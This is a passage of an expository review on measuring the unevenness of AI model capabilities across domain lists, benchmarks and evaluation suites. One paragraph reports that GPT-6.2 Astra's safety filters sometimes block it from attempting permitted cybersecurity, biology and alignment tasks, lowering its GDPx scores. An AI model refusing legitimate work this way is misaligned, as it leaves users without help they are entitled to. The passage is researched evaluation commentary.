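The ADeLe Team, which has developed its own scales for rating what tasks demand, argues that factor studies disagree mainly because they sample different models and benchmarks. In the team's view, factor analysis works for human intelligence because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling a broad range of tests. AI models, by contrast, change every few months, and the benchmark suites are small and cover only some kinds of task.

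Factor analysis detects abilities on which models currently differ, so it can miss the worst gaps in a capability profile. Suppose every current model scores about 5% at judging distances in photographs. This may be each model's greatest weakness, but no factor for it will appear because the scores don't vary. If some developers then solve the problem, scores will vary and a factor may emerge. Once all of them have solved it, the factor will disappear.

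The ADeLe Team also considers it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying capabilities and that they are jagged. But these beliefs conflict only if "jagged" means uneven relative to other models. In the three-model example, a single factor explains every difference between models, yet each model scores 30 to 50 points lower in law than in mathematics.

The criticism that the suites are narrow is stronger, though the ADeLe Team overstates it when describing Epoch AI's benchmarks as mostly reasoning and mathematics. Epoch AI's list also included coding, computer use and video. But no study has used anything like a representative sample of the tasks people might give a model, and it is unclear how one would draw such a sample.

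Adding people to the sample would probably change the factors more than adding another benchmark would. Ordinary adults solve most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles but do little better than chance on GPQA's graduate-level science questions. Many language models have shown the opposite pattern, so no single factor could rank people and those models correctly on both tests.

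## Domain lists taken from psychology, occupations and actual use

Factor studies derive their groupings from scores, so the groupings can change whenever researchers add models or benchmarks. Researchers can instead take a list of domains from outside AI testing and then look for tests for each domain. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list that could support a jaggedness profile. Lists of cognitive abilities come from psychology, lists of practical skills from the work people do, and lists of deployed impacts from how people use AI. Morris and colleagues think the best choice depends on who will read the profile.

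### Ten domains from human psychology

The best-known cognitive list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which is supported by about a century of factor analysis of people's scores on many kinds of mental test. *CDT* (Mo, Ma and colleagues, 2025) explains the theory's three levels: a single general ability at the top, broad abilities such as short-term memory below it, and narrow abilities such as induction (working out a rule from examples) at the bottom. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and over 80 narrow ones.

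Morris and colleagues see two advantages in such a list. Psychologists derived it in a principled way, and its ten to twenty main categories fit on one chart without hiding too many strengths and weaknesses.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) used CHC to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult. They left out six physical or sensory abilities, including smell, touch and movement, and drew ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, divided among narrower abilities, and a system with all 100 points counts as AGI. They describe the tasks and give examples rather than providing a fixed set of questions. Assessors judge by hand whether a model can do the tasks, so scores may differ between assessors.

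| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling, comprehension, composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Keeping track of text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
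| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 is more uneven than GPT-4 on this list, although none of its scores is lower. With each score expressed as a percentage of the maximum, the standard deviation across the ten domains rises from 26.9 to 31.3 points. Mathematics and literacy rose to full marks, while memory storage stayed at zero.

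Tasks that require processing images or sound account for two-fifths of GPT-5's 30-point improvement. These tasks carry all 20 points for visual and auditory processing and 8 of the 10 for working memory. GPT-4, as tested, could process neither images nor sound and scored none of these 28 points, while GPT-5 scored 12.

### How the weights and omissions affect the result

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weight to prioritise breadth, but accept that other weights could be reasonable. The table shows how the published scores change if the list is longer or shorter. The second row assumes that both models would score zero on the six omitted abilities.

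| Domains, equally weighted | Average, GPT-4 → GPT-5 | Standard deviation, GPT-4 → GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 27% → 57% | 26.9 → 31.3 |
| All ten plus the six omitted abilities | 17% → 36% | 24.9 → 37.1 |
| Nine, without long-term memory storage | 30% → 63% | 26.7 → 26.2 |
| Four: knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning | 45% → 90% | 29.6 → 12.2 |

GPT-5 is clearly more uneven than GPT-4 on the first two lists, about equally uneven on the third and far more even on the fourth. Someone who uses a model only for text might reasonably choose the fourth list and would conclude that GPT-5 was nearly complete.

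Splitting an ability also changes its weight. The version of CHC with 16 broad abilities treats long-term storage and retrieval as one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues split them, as more recent versions of the theory do, which gives long-term memory 20 points instead of 10. Merging the two would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%.

Several critics object to the total. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% in speed and nothing in memory storage would still earn 9 points for its speed, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes a similar objection and proposes a different average:

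M_p = [ (1/n) Σ sᵢᵖ ]^(1/p)

where sᵢ is the score in domain i and n is the number of domains. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Lower values of p give weak domains more influence, so p = 0 (taken as a limit) gives the geometric mean and p = −1 the harmonic mean. Fourati averages M_p over all values of p from −1 to 1 and gets 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

The 24% depends on the tiny positive number that Fourati substitutes for zero scores, because a single zero would make the geometric and harmonic means zero. Using the published domain scores, GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if that number is a millionth of full marks and 39% if it is one hundredth. Nobody can measure memory precisely enough to choose between these two values. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than the ordinary average to GPT-5's score of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the coloured-grid puzzles.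 This is weak support, since an easier benchmark would have matched the ordinary average instead.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated the objection to the total score. They warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be severely impaired by having no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. This answers Reynolds and Fourati fairly well, but it does not help if the domains are wrong.

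*a bad definition of agi*, a LessWrong post, criticizes Hendrycks and colleagues for drawing the boundaries of intelligence from theories of human minds and for disabling external tools when testing memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues regard search tools and very long prompts as workarounds that hide a missing ability. The post questions why they still let GPT-5 write out intermediate steps, since this arguably uses a strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic.

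Hendrycks and colleagues test memory separately because, they say, long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. It is less clear why a model shouldn't use an external memory tool that its users would have. If such a tool had earned GPT-5 half marks for memory storage, the standard deviation of its scores would be 25.2 points, and it would appear more even than GPT-4.

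### Three lists from one theory

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) list of cognitive abilities has the advantage of predating the dispute about AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that nobody can narrow such a list after seeing a system's results without declaring a revision. But researchers still choose how to adapt the tests and weight the domains, and the paper says they should disclose those choices.

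Other researchers have made very different selections from CHC. Mo and colleagues began with 82 narrow abilities and removed those that did not involve language, those that amounted to subject knowledge, and those they considered less important for models than for people, including memory. They then added a few skills, such as breaking a problem into parts, for a total of 16 abilities. Induction proved too broad to label consistently, so they replaced it with three narrower abilities, bringing the total to 18.

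*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) keeps only five broad domains and gives half the total weight to one of them, sensory and motor skill. A text-only model with full marks in the other four would score 50%.

The list by Mo and colleagues therefore omits memory storage, GPT-5's worst domain in the Hendrycks profile. They wanted to label training data, and memory may not matter much for that. But knowing that a list "comes from CHC" doesn't help a reader much in judging which weaknesses it can reveal.

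Morris and colleagues worry that a list of human cognitive abilities may miss AI skills that people don't have. They also worry that without evidence that cognitive tests predict practical performance, users can't tell what a low score means for their work. The factors found among language models also often differ from CHC's categories.

### Rating items instead of sorting them

A contract question that requires an interest calculation belongs partly to law and partly to mathematics, but most domain lists would force a choice between the two. The ADeLe Team instead rates each item on 18 scales, using written rubrics that describe how much of an ability the item demands. The contract question might require a lot of quantitative reasoning, some legal knowledge and moderately careful reading.

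Plotting a model's success rate against the level of demand on each scale produces 18 curves, which together form its capability profile. One could summarise each curve by, for instance, the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The OECD's AI capability indicators also use scales, but experts judge each system's level instead of calculating it from test results.

The ADeLe Team tested whether the ratings could predict which items 15 models would answer correctly. For new items from familiar tasks, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. For tasks the predictor had not seen, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.85. The ratings can therefore help predict performance on unfamiliar tasks, which a domain average often can't.

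Ratings can also show whether a benchmark's items fit its name. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers intended to measure with those the items actually demanded. The highest validity score was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero, including two called "Reasoning" and "Data Analysis". The standard may be too strict, since almost any question demands some ability that its author wasn't trying to test. Still, these results are a good reason not to assign benchmarks to domains by name.

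The scales remove the boundaries between domains, but researchers still have to choose how many scales to use. Five of the 18 concern knowledge of different fields, so knowledge would make up 28% of an equally weighted average, compared with 10% for Hendrycks and colleagues. The ADeLe Team argues that the initial choice of taxonomy matters little if researchers then check how well it predicts results. That is plausible for prediction but less so for measuring spread, because splitting one scale into three could change the standard deviation without changing the predictions.

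The first version dates from March 2025. The ADeLe Team has called for new versions because models and agents have since become much more powerful.

### Occupations and GDPval

Most people find scores for practical skills easier to interpret than scores for cognitive abilities. An accountant who wants to know whether a model can prepare a tax return learns more from a score in accounting than from one in working memory. Many benchmarks already test practical skills, so a profile of these skills may need few new tests.

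Governments maintain long lists of such skills. O*NET, a database from the US Department of Labor, describes the tasks in each occupation and rates their importance and frequency. ESCO is the European Commission's classification of skills and occupations. Morris and colleagues report 232 work activities in O*NET and about 14,000 skills in ESCO. Testing every ESCO skill with just ten items would take about 140,000 items, so in practice somebody has to choose a subset, which is hard to do in a principled way. Jobs also vary between countries and change over time, partly because of AI.

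*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, uses an explicit rule to select occupations. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP) and, within each sector, the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total pay. GPT-4o labelled every O*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

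Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks based on their own work for each of the resulting 44 occupations. A typical task takes an expert seven hours. On a smaller public set of 220 tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

The 60% rule has a large effect on measured unevenness because it excludes occupations made up mostly of physical work, where a language model could do very little and would probably score lowest. Even in the chosen occupations, GDPval omits manual tasks and work that depends on unwritten know-how, private personal data, specialised commercial software or talking to other people. The model also receives all the instructions and files at the start, whereas workers often have to find out what the task is.

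Sector size and pay determine which occupations enter GDPval, but each has the same number of tasks, so an occupation with a large wage bill counts no more than one that barely qualified. The public set has only five tasks per occupation, so an occupation's score could have a standard error as high as 22 points. With an error that large, the scores are weak evidence of whether a model is better at law than at nursing.

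In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. It was strongest on appearance, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work, including by converting files to images and looking at them, eliminated the squares and reduced serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files from 86% to 64%.

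GPT-5 had scored only 4 out of 10 for visual processing on the cognitive list, but some of its layout errors came from not viewing the images. It used its ability to view images in only 15% of cases without the prompt, compared with 97% with it.

OpenAI did not report a GDPval score for its later model GPT-6 Astra, according to a news report by EconoTimes (2026).

### Lists drawn from use

A third approach is to take domains from records of what people ask models to do. Analysts sample conversations, have people or a language model label each one by topic or task, and use the common labels as domains. Morris and colleagues cite analyses of this kind from Anthropic and OpenAI. They think such lists could be particularly valuable to policymakers because the lists cover what AI is doing in the economy rather than what it might do in principle. The same records provide the shares of use that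 Gans's weighting requires.

The drawback of basing the list on actual use is that it changes whenever people's habits do. Suppose an analyst counts every category with at least 5% of conversations as a domain, and a model scores 85 in writing, 80 in coding, 75 in everyday advice and 40 in legal questions. If legal questions make up 4% of conversations, the list has three domains and the standard deviation is 4.1 points. If their share rises to 6%, legal questions become a fourth domain and the standard deviation increases to 17.7 points, even though the model hasn't changed.

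Usage lists probably also make models look more even than they are. People who find that a model handles legal questions badly tend to stop asking them, and the category may then fall below the threshold. If a later model does better, people may start asking again only after a delay. Morris and colleagues call this kind of framework lagging by definition.

Benchmark designers can avoid waiting for usage data by predicting where AI will matter, but their choice of domains then depends on the forecast being right. The research firm SemiAnalysis took this approach with GDPx, a benchmark it released in November 2026. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, argue that choosing domains by share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors where the best models earn high returns. Their 11 domains include chip design, biology, law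 and software engineering, but not government, real estate or insurance.

### Domains that few people study

A list of domains drawn up without regard to existing benchmarks is likely to include some with few tests. In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, published in July 2026, Fang, Wo and colleagues list 14 domains based on human cognition, from perception and memory to cultural competence and moral reasoning. They used several language models to classify 15,934 papers about language models from four major conferences held between 2023 and 2025.

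| Domain | Share of papers | Number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Language meaning | 22.3% | 3,551 |
| Reasoning | 21.3% | 3,388 |
| Planning and decision-making | 13.5% | 2,149 |
| Perception | 12.3% | 1,954 |
| Each of the six least-studied domains | Under 2% | Under 319 |

A paper could count towards several domains. Language meaning and reasoning appeared together in 1,864 papers, about 2.5 times as many as expected if researchers chose the two topics independently.

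Research was also narrow within domains. Fang and colleagues divided the 14 domains into 91 subskills. In ten domains, a single subskill appeared in at least 90% of the papers, so most research on a domain may reveal little about the rest of it.

These are counts of papers, not of benchmarks or test items. But Fang and colleagues cite a review of 445 benchmarks that found a similar concentration, with reasoning alone making up 18.5% of everything tested.

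Domains with few tests are hard to weight in any average. In an equally weighted profile, the six least-studied domains would make up 43% of the total, though each might be measured by only one or two small benchmarks. Their scores would be noisy, and a flaw in one benchmark could look like a major weakness in the model. Weighting by the amount of available evidence would nearly remove these domains, since together they appear in fewer than 12% of the papers. Keeping them in the profile and stating how many benchmarks and items support each score would be safer. If a domain has only one benchmark, the spread across benchmarks within that domain is unknown and should not be treated as zero.

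### GPT-6.2 Astra on two lists

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, ranks first on GDPx with 19.3%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had a similar profile. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that it set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software engineering index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

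Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's low scores on GDPx may reflect safety filters rather than a lack of ability. The filters sometimes block the model from attempting tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (the study of how to make AI act as intended). Gemini 4 Neon scores highest in biology, which Kan and colleagues attribute to more frequent refusals by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. They also publish a ranking that leaves out these three domains, and consider either ranking defensible. A laboratory choosing a model for biology should probably use the ranking that includes them, because a refusal helps it no more than a wrong answer does.

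The ten cognitive domains would show a different set of weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues published profiles only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so for a newer model one has to fit other results into their domains. The mathematics score would be at or near the maximum, since OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. The score for on-the-spot reasoning is less certain. EconoTimes reports that on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of abstract puzzle tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard test software and 99.9% with software adapted to OpenAI's models.

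Software engineering would not appear in the cognitive profile, because none of the ten domains covers coding. Long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero, has no domain of its own in GDPx. A model that forgets everything between sessions could still rank first on GDPx if each task supplies the necessary information. But it might make a poor employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Finding out whether memory is part of the reason would require testing whether a model can use something it learned in an earlier session.

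## What changes when benchmarks enter or leave a suite

The same domains can be tested with different benchmarks, and the benchmarks in a suite change often. Organisations that run suites add tests that current models fail and remove tests that nearly all of them pass. Such a change can make a model look more or less uneven even though the model itself is the same. Over several generations of models, these changes can create an apparent trend in unevenness or hide a real one.

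### Keeping the tasks that models fail

In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-bench Hard from 23 BIG-bench tasks on which earlier language models had not beaten the average human rater. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but the suite gives a poor picture of a model's overall profile because it leaves out the tasks on which those earlier models had already beaten the average rater.

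The rule for selecting tasks affects the spread as well as the average. Suppose a model's z-scores on a large collection of tasks follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we keep only the tasks with negative z-scores, the mean falls to −0.80 and the standard deviation to 0.60. The model looks weaker and more even because the selection removed all its strengths. If the selected tasks instead form one domain in a larger profile, that domain's low average will usually make the profile more uneven.

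Artificial Analysis applies a similar rule to part of its main index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index uses a "hard subset" of CritPt v2, which has 70 physics problems. The firm removed the 30 problems that seven leading models had all solved in five out of five attempts and kept the other 40. If one of those seven models scores 50% on the hard subset, its score on the full set would be (30 + 20)/70 = 71%. Using the subset lowers that model's physics score by 21 points and multiplies the differences among the seven models' scores by 70/40 = 1.75.

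Luck also affects which tasks a model fails. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 problems, tries each once, and we keep the 50 or so that it missed. Its score on these is 0%, but if it tried them again, it would solve about half. A new model with the same ability would therefore seem to have improved by about 50 points.

The CritPt rule largely avoids this issue because it keeps a problem unless all 35 attempts succeed. But it also keeps some easy problems. If every model has a 98% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of all 35 attempts succeeding is 49%, so about half of such problems would stay in the hard subset.

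### Dropping the tasks that models pass

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year even on Humanity's Last Exam.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks, most of them widely used. They compared the gap between the best and fifth-best model with the uncertainty of the scores:

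S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of their difference. S is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to the uncertainty, and close to 0 when it is large. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (S of at least 0.7). The share was 43% among benchmarks less than two years old and 55% among those over five years old, though the relationship with age was not statistically significant. BIG-bench Hard was one of the older benchmarks that remained unsaturated.

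The figure of 29 depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If two models score 90% and 88% on a benchmark with 10,000 questions, their rule treats it as having 100 questions, which gives a standard error of 4.4 points and an S of 0.82, which is high. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.44 points and S is practically zero. When they used the full number of questions for every benchmark, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation categories.

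S also doesn't account for how close the models are to full marks. If five models all scored about 20%, the benchmark would look saturated even though the models still had plenty of room to improve. Akhtar and colleagues call this case stagnation and define it separately from saturation, but accept that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice. The distinction matters for a capability profile because removing a benchmark where every model has full marks removes a strength, while removing one where every model is stuck at 20% removes a weakness.

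### Preferring tests that are easy to run and score

Convenience affects the choice too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's measure of general ability. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and it requires the ones it runs itself to be easy to run. It ran five benchmarks itself for the 2025 version, and three of them tested mathematics.

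Scores in the index must also lie between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI leaves out benchmarks that use Elo ratings, which rank models by the results of paired comparisons. These include WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by different models. Judgements about design or writing are therefore often harder to include than mathematics problems with a single correct answer.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their 38 benchmarks are probably biased towards mathematics and reasoning, and that benchmarks often lack realism. Models may be unusually strong in domains where answers are easy to check, because developers can use automatic checks for training as well as testing. If so, a suite chosen for convenience would leave out many of the models' weaknesses and make them look more even than they are. Such a suite could also make them look more uneven than they are if it included one very weak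 area and left out several middling ones.

### How a ceiling creates a trend

The statistical model that Ho and colleagues use shows how a fixed suite loses spread. It gives each AI model a single capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α controls how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C = D. The curve is steep around that point and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

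Suppose a suite has a coding benchmark with difficulty D = 0 and a law benchmark with D = 2, both with α = 1. Three generations of a model have capabilities of 1, 3 and 5. The table gives their scores on this suite and on a harder one, in which both difficulties are 2 units higher.

| Generation | Original suite: coding, law | Gap | Harder suite: coding, law | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (C = 1) | 73%, 27% | 46 | 27%, 5% | 22 |
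| Second (C = 3) | 95%, 73% | 22 | 73%, 27% | 46 |
| Third (C = 5) | 99%, 95% | 4 | 95%, 73% | 22 |

The second generation is much more even than the first on the original suite but much less even on the harder one. Yet the law benchmark is always 2 units harder than the coding benchmark, and each generation improves by the same 2 units. The gap between the two scores grows as the better score rises from the floor and shrinks as it approaches the ceiling.

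Someone who introduced the harder suite together with the second generation would report a gap of 46 points for both generations and conclude that nothing had changed. Writing G for the gap, we can split the reported change into an effect of the suite and an effect of the model:

reported change = [G(new model, new suite) − G(new model, old suite)] + [G(new model, old suite) − G(old model, old suite)]

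Here the first bracket is 46 − 22 = +24 and the second is 22 − 46 = −24, so the two effects cancel. The split also depends on which suite we use to compare the two generations. If we used the new suite, the model effect would be +24 and the suite effect −24. It is therefore best to run both models on both suites and report all four gaps.

Replacing only the saturated benchmark can reverse a profile. If the second generation's coding benchmark, with a score of 95%, is replaced by one with D = 2, the model scores 73% in both subjects and looks even. If the replacement has D = 4, the coding score drops to 27% and coding appears to be the model's main weakness.

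A human baseline helps because a harder test usually lowers people's scores too, but it does not remove the ceiling. As calculated earlier, a model with full marks on both AIME 2025 and ARC-AGI-1 has a jaggedness index of 0.47. If the suite stayed the same, every later model with full marks would also have an index of 0.47, whatever its other weaknesses.

### One index in 2026

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index has changed much faster than most suites. The table lists the main changes to its contents between January and October 2026, based on Artificial Analysis's published version history.

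| Version | Benchmarks that left | Benchmarks that entered |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.1 (June) | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, Tau2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tau3-Banking |
| 4.2 (September) | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 (September) | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tau3-Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
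| 5.0 (October) | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2 (Hard Subset) |

None of the ten evaluations in version 4.0 remains in its January form. Artificial Analysis (2026) said it removed some because they were saturated. For example, it dropped IFBench, a test of following exact instructions, because the test no longer distinguished leading models well enough. The firm has also moved towards tests with private questions or answers, to make the results harder for developers to game. These tests made up 20% of the index in version 4.1, 40% in version 4.2 and 60% in version 5.0.

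Harder tests lower scores. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 when version 4.0 of the suite replaced its predecessor. Four models received scores just before version 4.2 and again under version 4.3, all in September 2026.

| Model | 1 September | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
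| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The order stayed the same and the range hardly moved, from 5 points to 6, but the profiles behind these totals changed considerably. On 1 September, Claude Fable 5.1 had 91.4% on the version of Terminal-Bench then in use and 59.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, so work in a terminal looked like a great strength. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis gave the same model 52.0%, below its score on Humanity's Last Exam.

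Removing a benchmark can have as much effect as making it harder. In the earlier June profile of Claude Fable 5, the science and knowledge domain consisted of GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. If we leave out GPQA because it is saturated, the domain's score drops from 73.0% to 53.3%. The range of the three domain scores rises from 4.6 to 24.0 points, and their standard deviation rises from 2.1 to 10.4. Removing GPQA makes sense for ranking leading models, but Claude Fable 5 still answers graduate-level science questions well, and a profile of its abilities should arguably include them.

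The measured progress between generations also changed with the suite. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* describes GPT-6 Astra as performing similarly to GPT-5.6 Sol on the index at its launch. Artificial Analysis (2026) put it 4 points ahead on version 4.2 and 6 points ahead on version 4.3 (53 against 47). Terminal-Bench 4.0 accounts for about 1.9 of those 6 points, because it has a 10% weight and GPT-6 Astra scored 19.2 points higher on it.

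GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase (office projects) and SciCode (scientific programming), and GPT-6 Astra did better on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA (business workflows). A month later, version 5.0 removed SciCode and kept the other three. Removing a benchmark can favour one model over another even if nobody intends it to.

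A category can keep its name while its benchmarks change. In version 4.3, the General category combined AA-Omniscience, GDP.pdf and AA-LCR. In version 5.0, it combines AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, a revised version of a benchmark that used to count as scientific reasoning. GDP.pdf has moved to Knowledge Work. A model's General score could therefore rise or fall between September and October even if the model stayed the same. Raschka warns that scores from different versions of the index may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models.

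Scores can shift even when the benchmarks stay the same. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that grade some of the answers, and scores rose slightly. In September, it raised the time limit for running SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds so that slow but correct programs would no longer count as failures.

### Later versions of HELM

HELM has changed more slowly but just as thoroughly. The original had 16 core scenarios. HELM Lite, from 2023, has ten, including some on medicine, law and translation. HELM Capabilities, from 2025, has five benchmarks, one each for general knowledge, reasoning, instruction following, dialogue and mathematics. None of the five was among the original 16, though MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, which was.

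Comparing the HELM profiles of a 2022 model and a 2025 model would show little about whether language models have become more even, because the later profile drops summarisation and toxicity detection and adds a separate score for mathematics. Answering that question would require running the old model on the new benchmarks, or the new model on the old ones.

### Random subsets

Researchers have long known that the choice of tasks affects rankings. Dehghani and colleagues named the problem in *The Benchmark Lottery* in 2021. More recent studies measure how much this choice matters by varying which benchmarks a suite includes.

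Ho and colleagues removed benchmarks at random from their collection, refitted the capability scale and calculated how fast leading models had improved. They did this 100 times. The median rate was 0.54 capability units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 (0.56 units). 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64, and the full collection gave 0.55. Removing individual benchmarks therefore has fairly little effect on the estimate of overall progress.

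The method reduces each model to one number before measuring anything, so this does not show that the spread within each model is robust. The unevenness is in the differences between a model's actual scores and the scores predicted from its overall capability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can identify where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Dropping GeoBench would remove a relative weakness from the Claude profiles and a relative strength from the Gemini ones, but the overall rate of progress would probably stay close to 0.55.

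Random removal also can't correct for gaps in the collection. If mathematics and reasoning are overrepresented among the 38 benchmarks, they will be overrepresented in most random subsets too. The interval from 0.43 to 0.64 reflects uncertainty about which of these benchmarks to use, but it doesn't account for tasks that none of them cover.

Epoch AI's common scale partly solves the problem of benchmark turnover. New benchmarks can enter without making old models incomparable, as long as enough models have taken both the old and new benchmarks. But Epoch AI refits the whole scale when new results arrive, so a model's score may shift slightly even if its own data have not changed.

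Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for domains such as mathematics and software engineering. A model gets a domain score only if it scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that domain, which reduces distortion from floor and ceiling effects. However, Epoch AI scales every domain to the same level as the general index, so a mathematics score of 160 means that the model does as well in mathematics as expected for a general score of 160. Models could therefore have equal scores in law and mathematics even if all of them were far worse at law.

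### Removing the most favourable tests

Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied a more demanding test to ten public leaderboards covering language, vision, speech, video, tabular data and forecasting. For each pair of leading models, Oh asked how many datasets would have to be removed for the model with the lower average to overtake the other. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one dataset and by 1 on another, but loses by 2 on each of three more. A leads by 1 point on average, but removing the first dataset, 20% of the total, puts B ahead. A wins on only 40% of the datasets.

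Oh called a comparison fragile if removing at most 20% of the datasets could reverse it, if the winner did better on at most 60% of the datasets, or if the average lead was small relative to its variation across datasets. The table gives results for five of the leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Datasets or subjects | Pairs reversible by removing up to 20% | Fragile pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (language models) | 57 | 35% | 39% |
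| LiveBench (language models) | 21 | 36% | 44% |
| VBench (video generation) | 16 | 47% | 54% |
| TabArena Binary (tables of data) | 30 | 59% | 61% |
| TSFM-Bench, squared error (forecasting) | 72 | 75% | 75% |

Reversals were most common in forecasting, where the datasets come from very different processes. Oh describes language model rankings as fairly stable by comparison and suggests this may be because the leading models have similar designs. Even so, about a third of the comparisons between language models could be reversed. On HELM MMLU, fragility was highest among the top ten models, whose ranking usually attracts the most attention.

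These percentages describe the worst case, because Oh removed the datasets most favourable to the winner. A random removal of the same size would reverse far fewer comparisons. The worst case still matters when the people who choose the suite have an interest in the outcome.

The results on HELM MMLU were about the same with seven subjects as with all 57, so lengthening the suite did little to make comparisons less fragile. This makes sense if the fragility comes from models having different strengths. If one model is better at law and another at physics, a larger sample of subjects will confirm that difference instead of averaging it away. Fragile comparisons are thus indirect evidence that models have different profiles, though they don't show how uneven any one model is.

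### The same order with different distances

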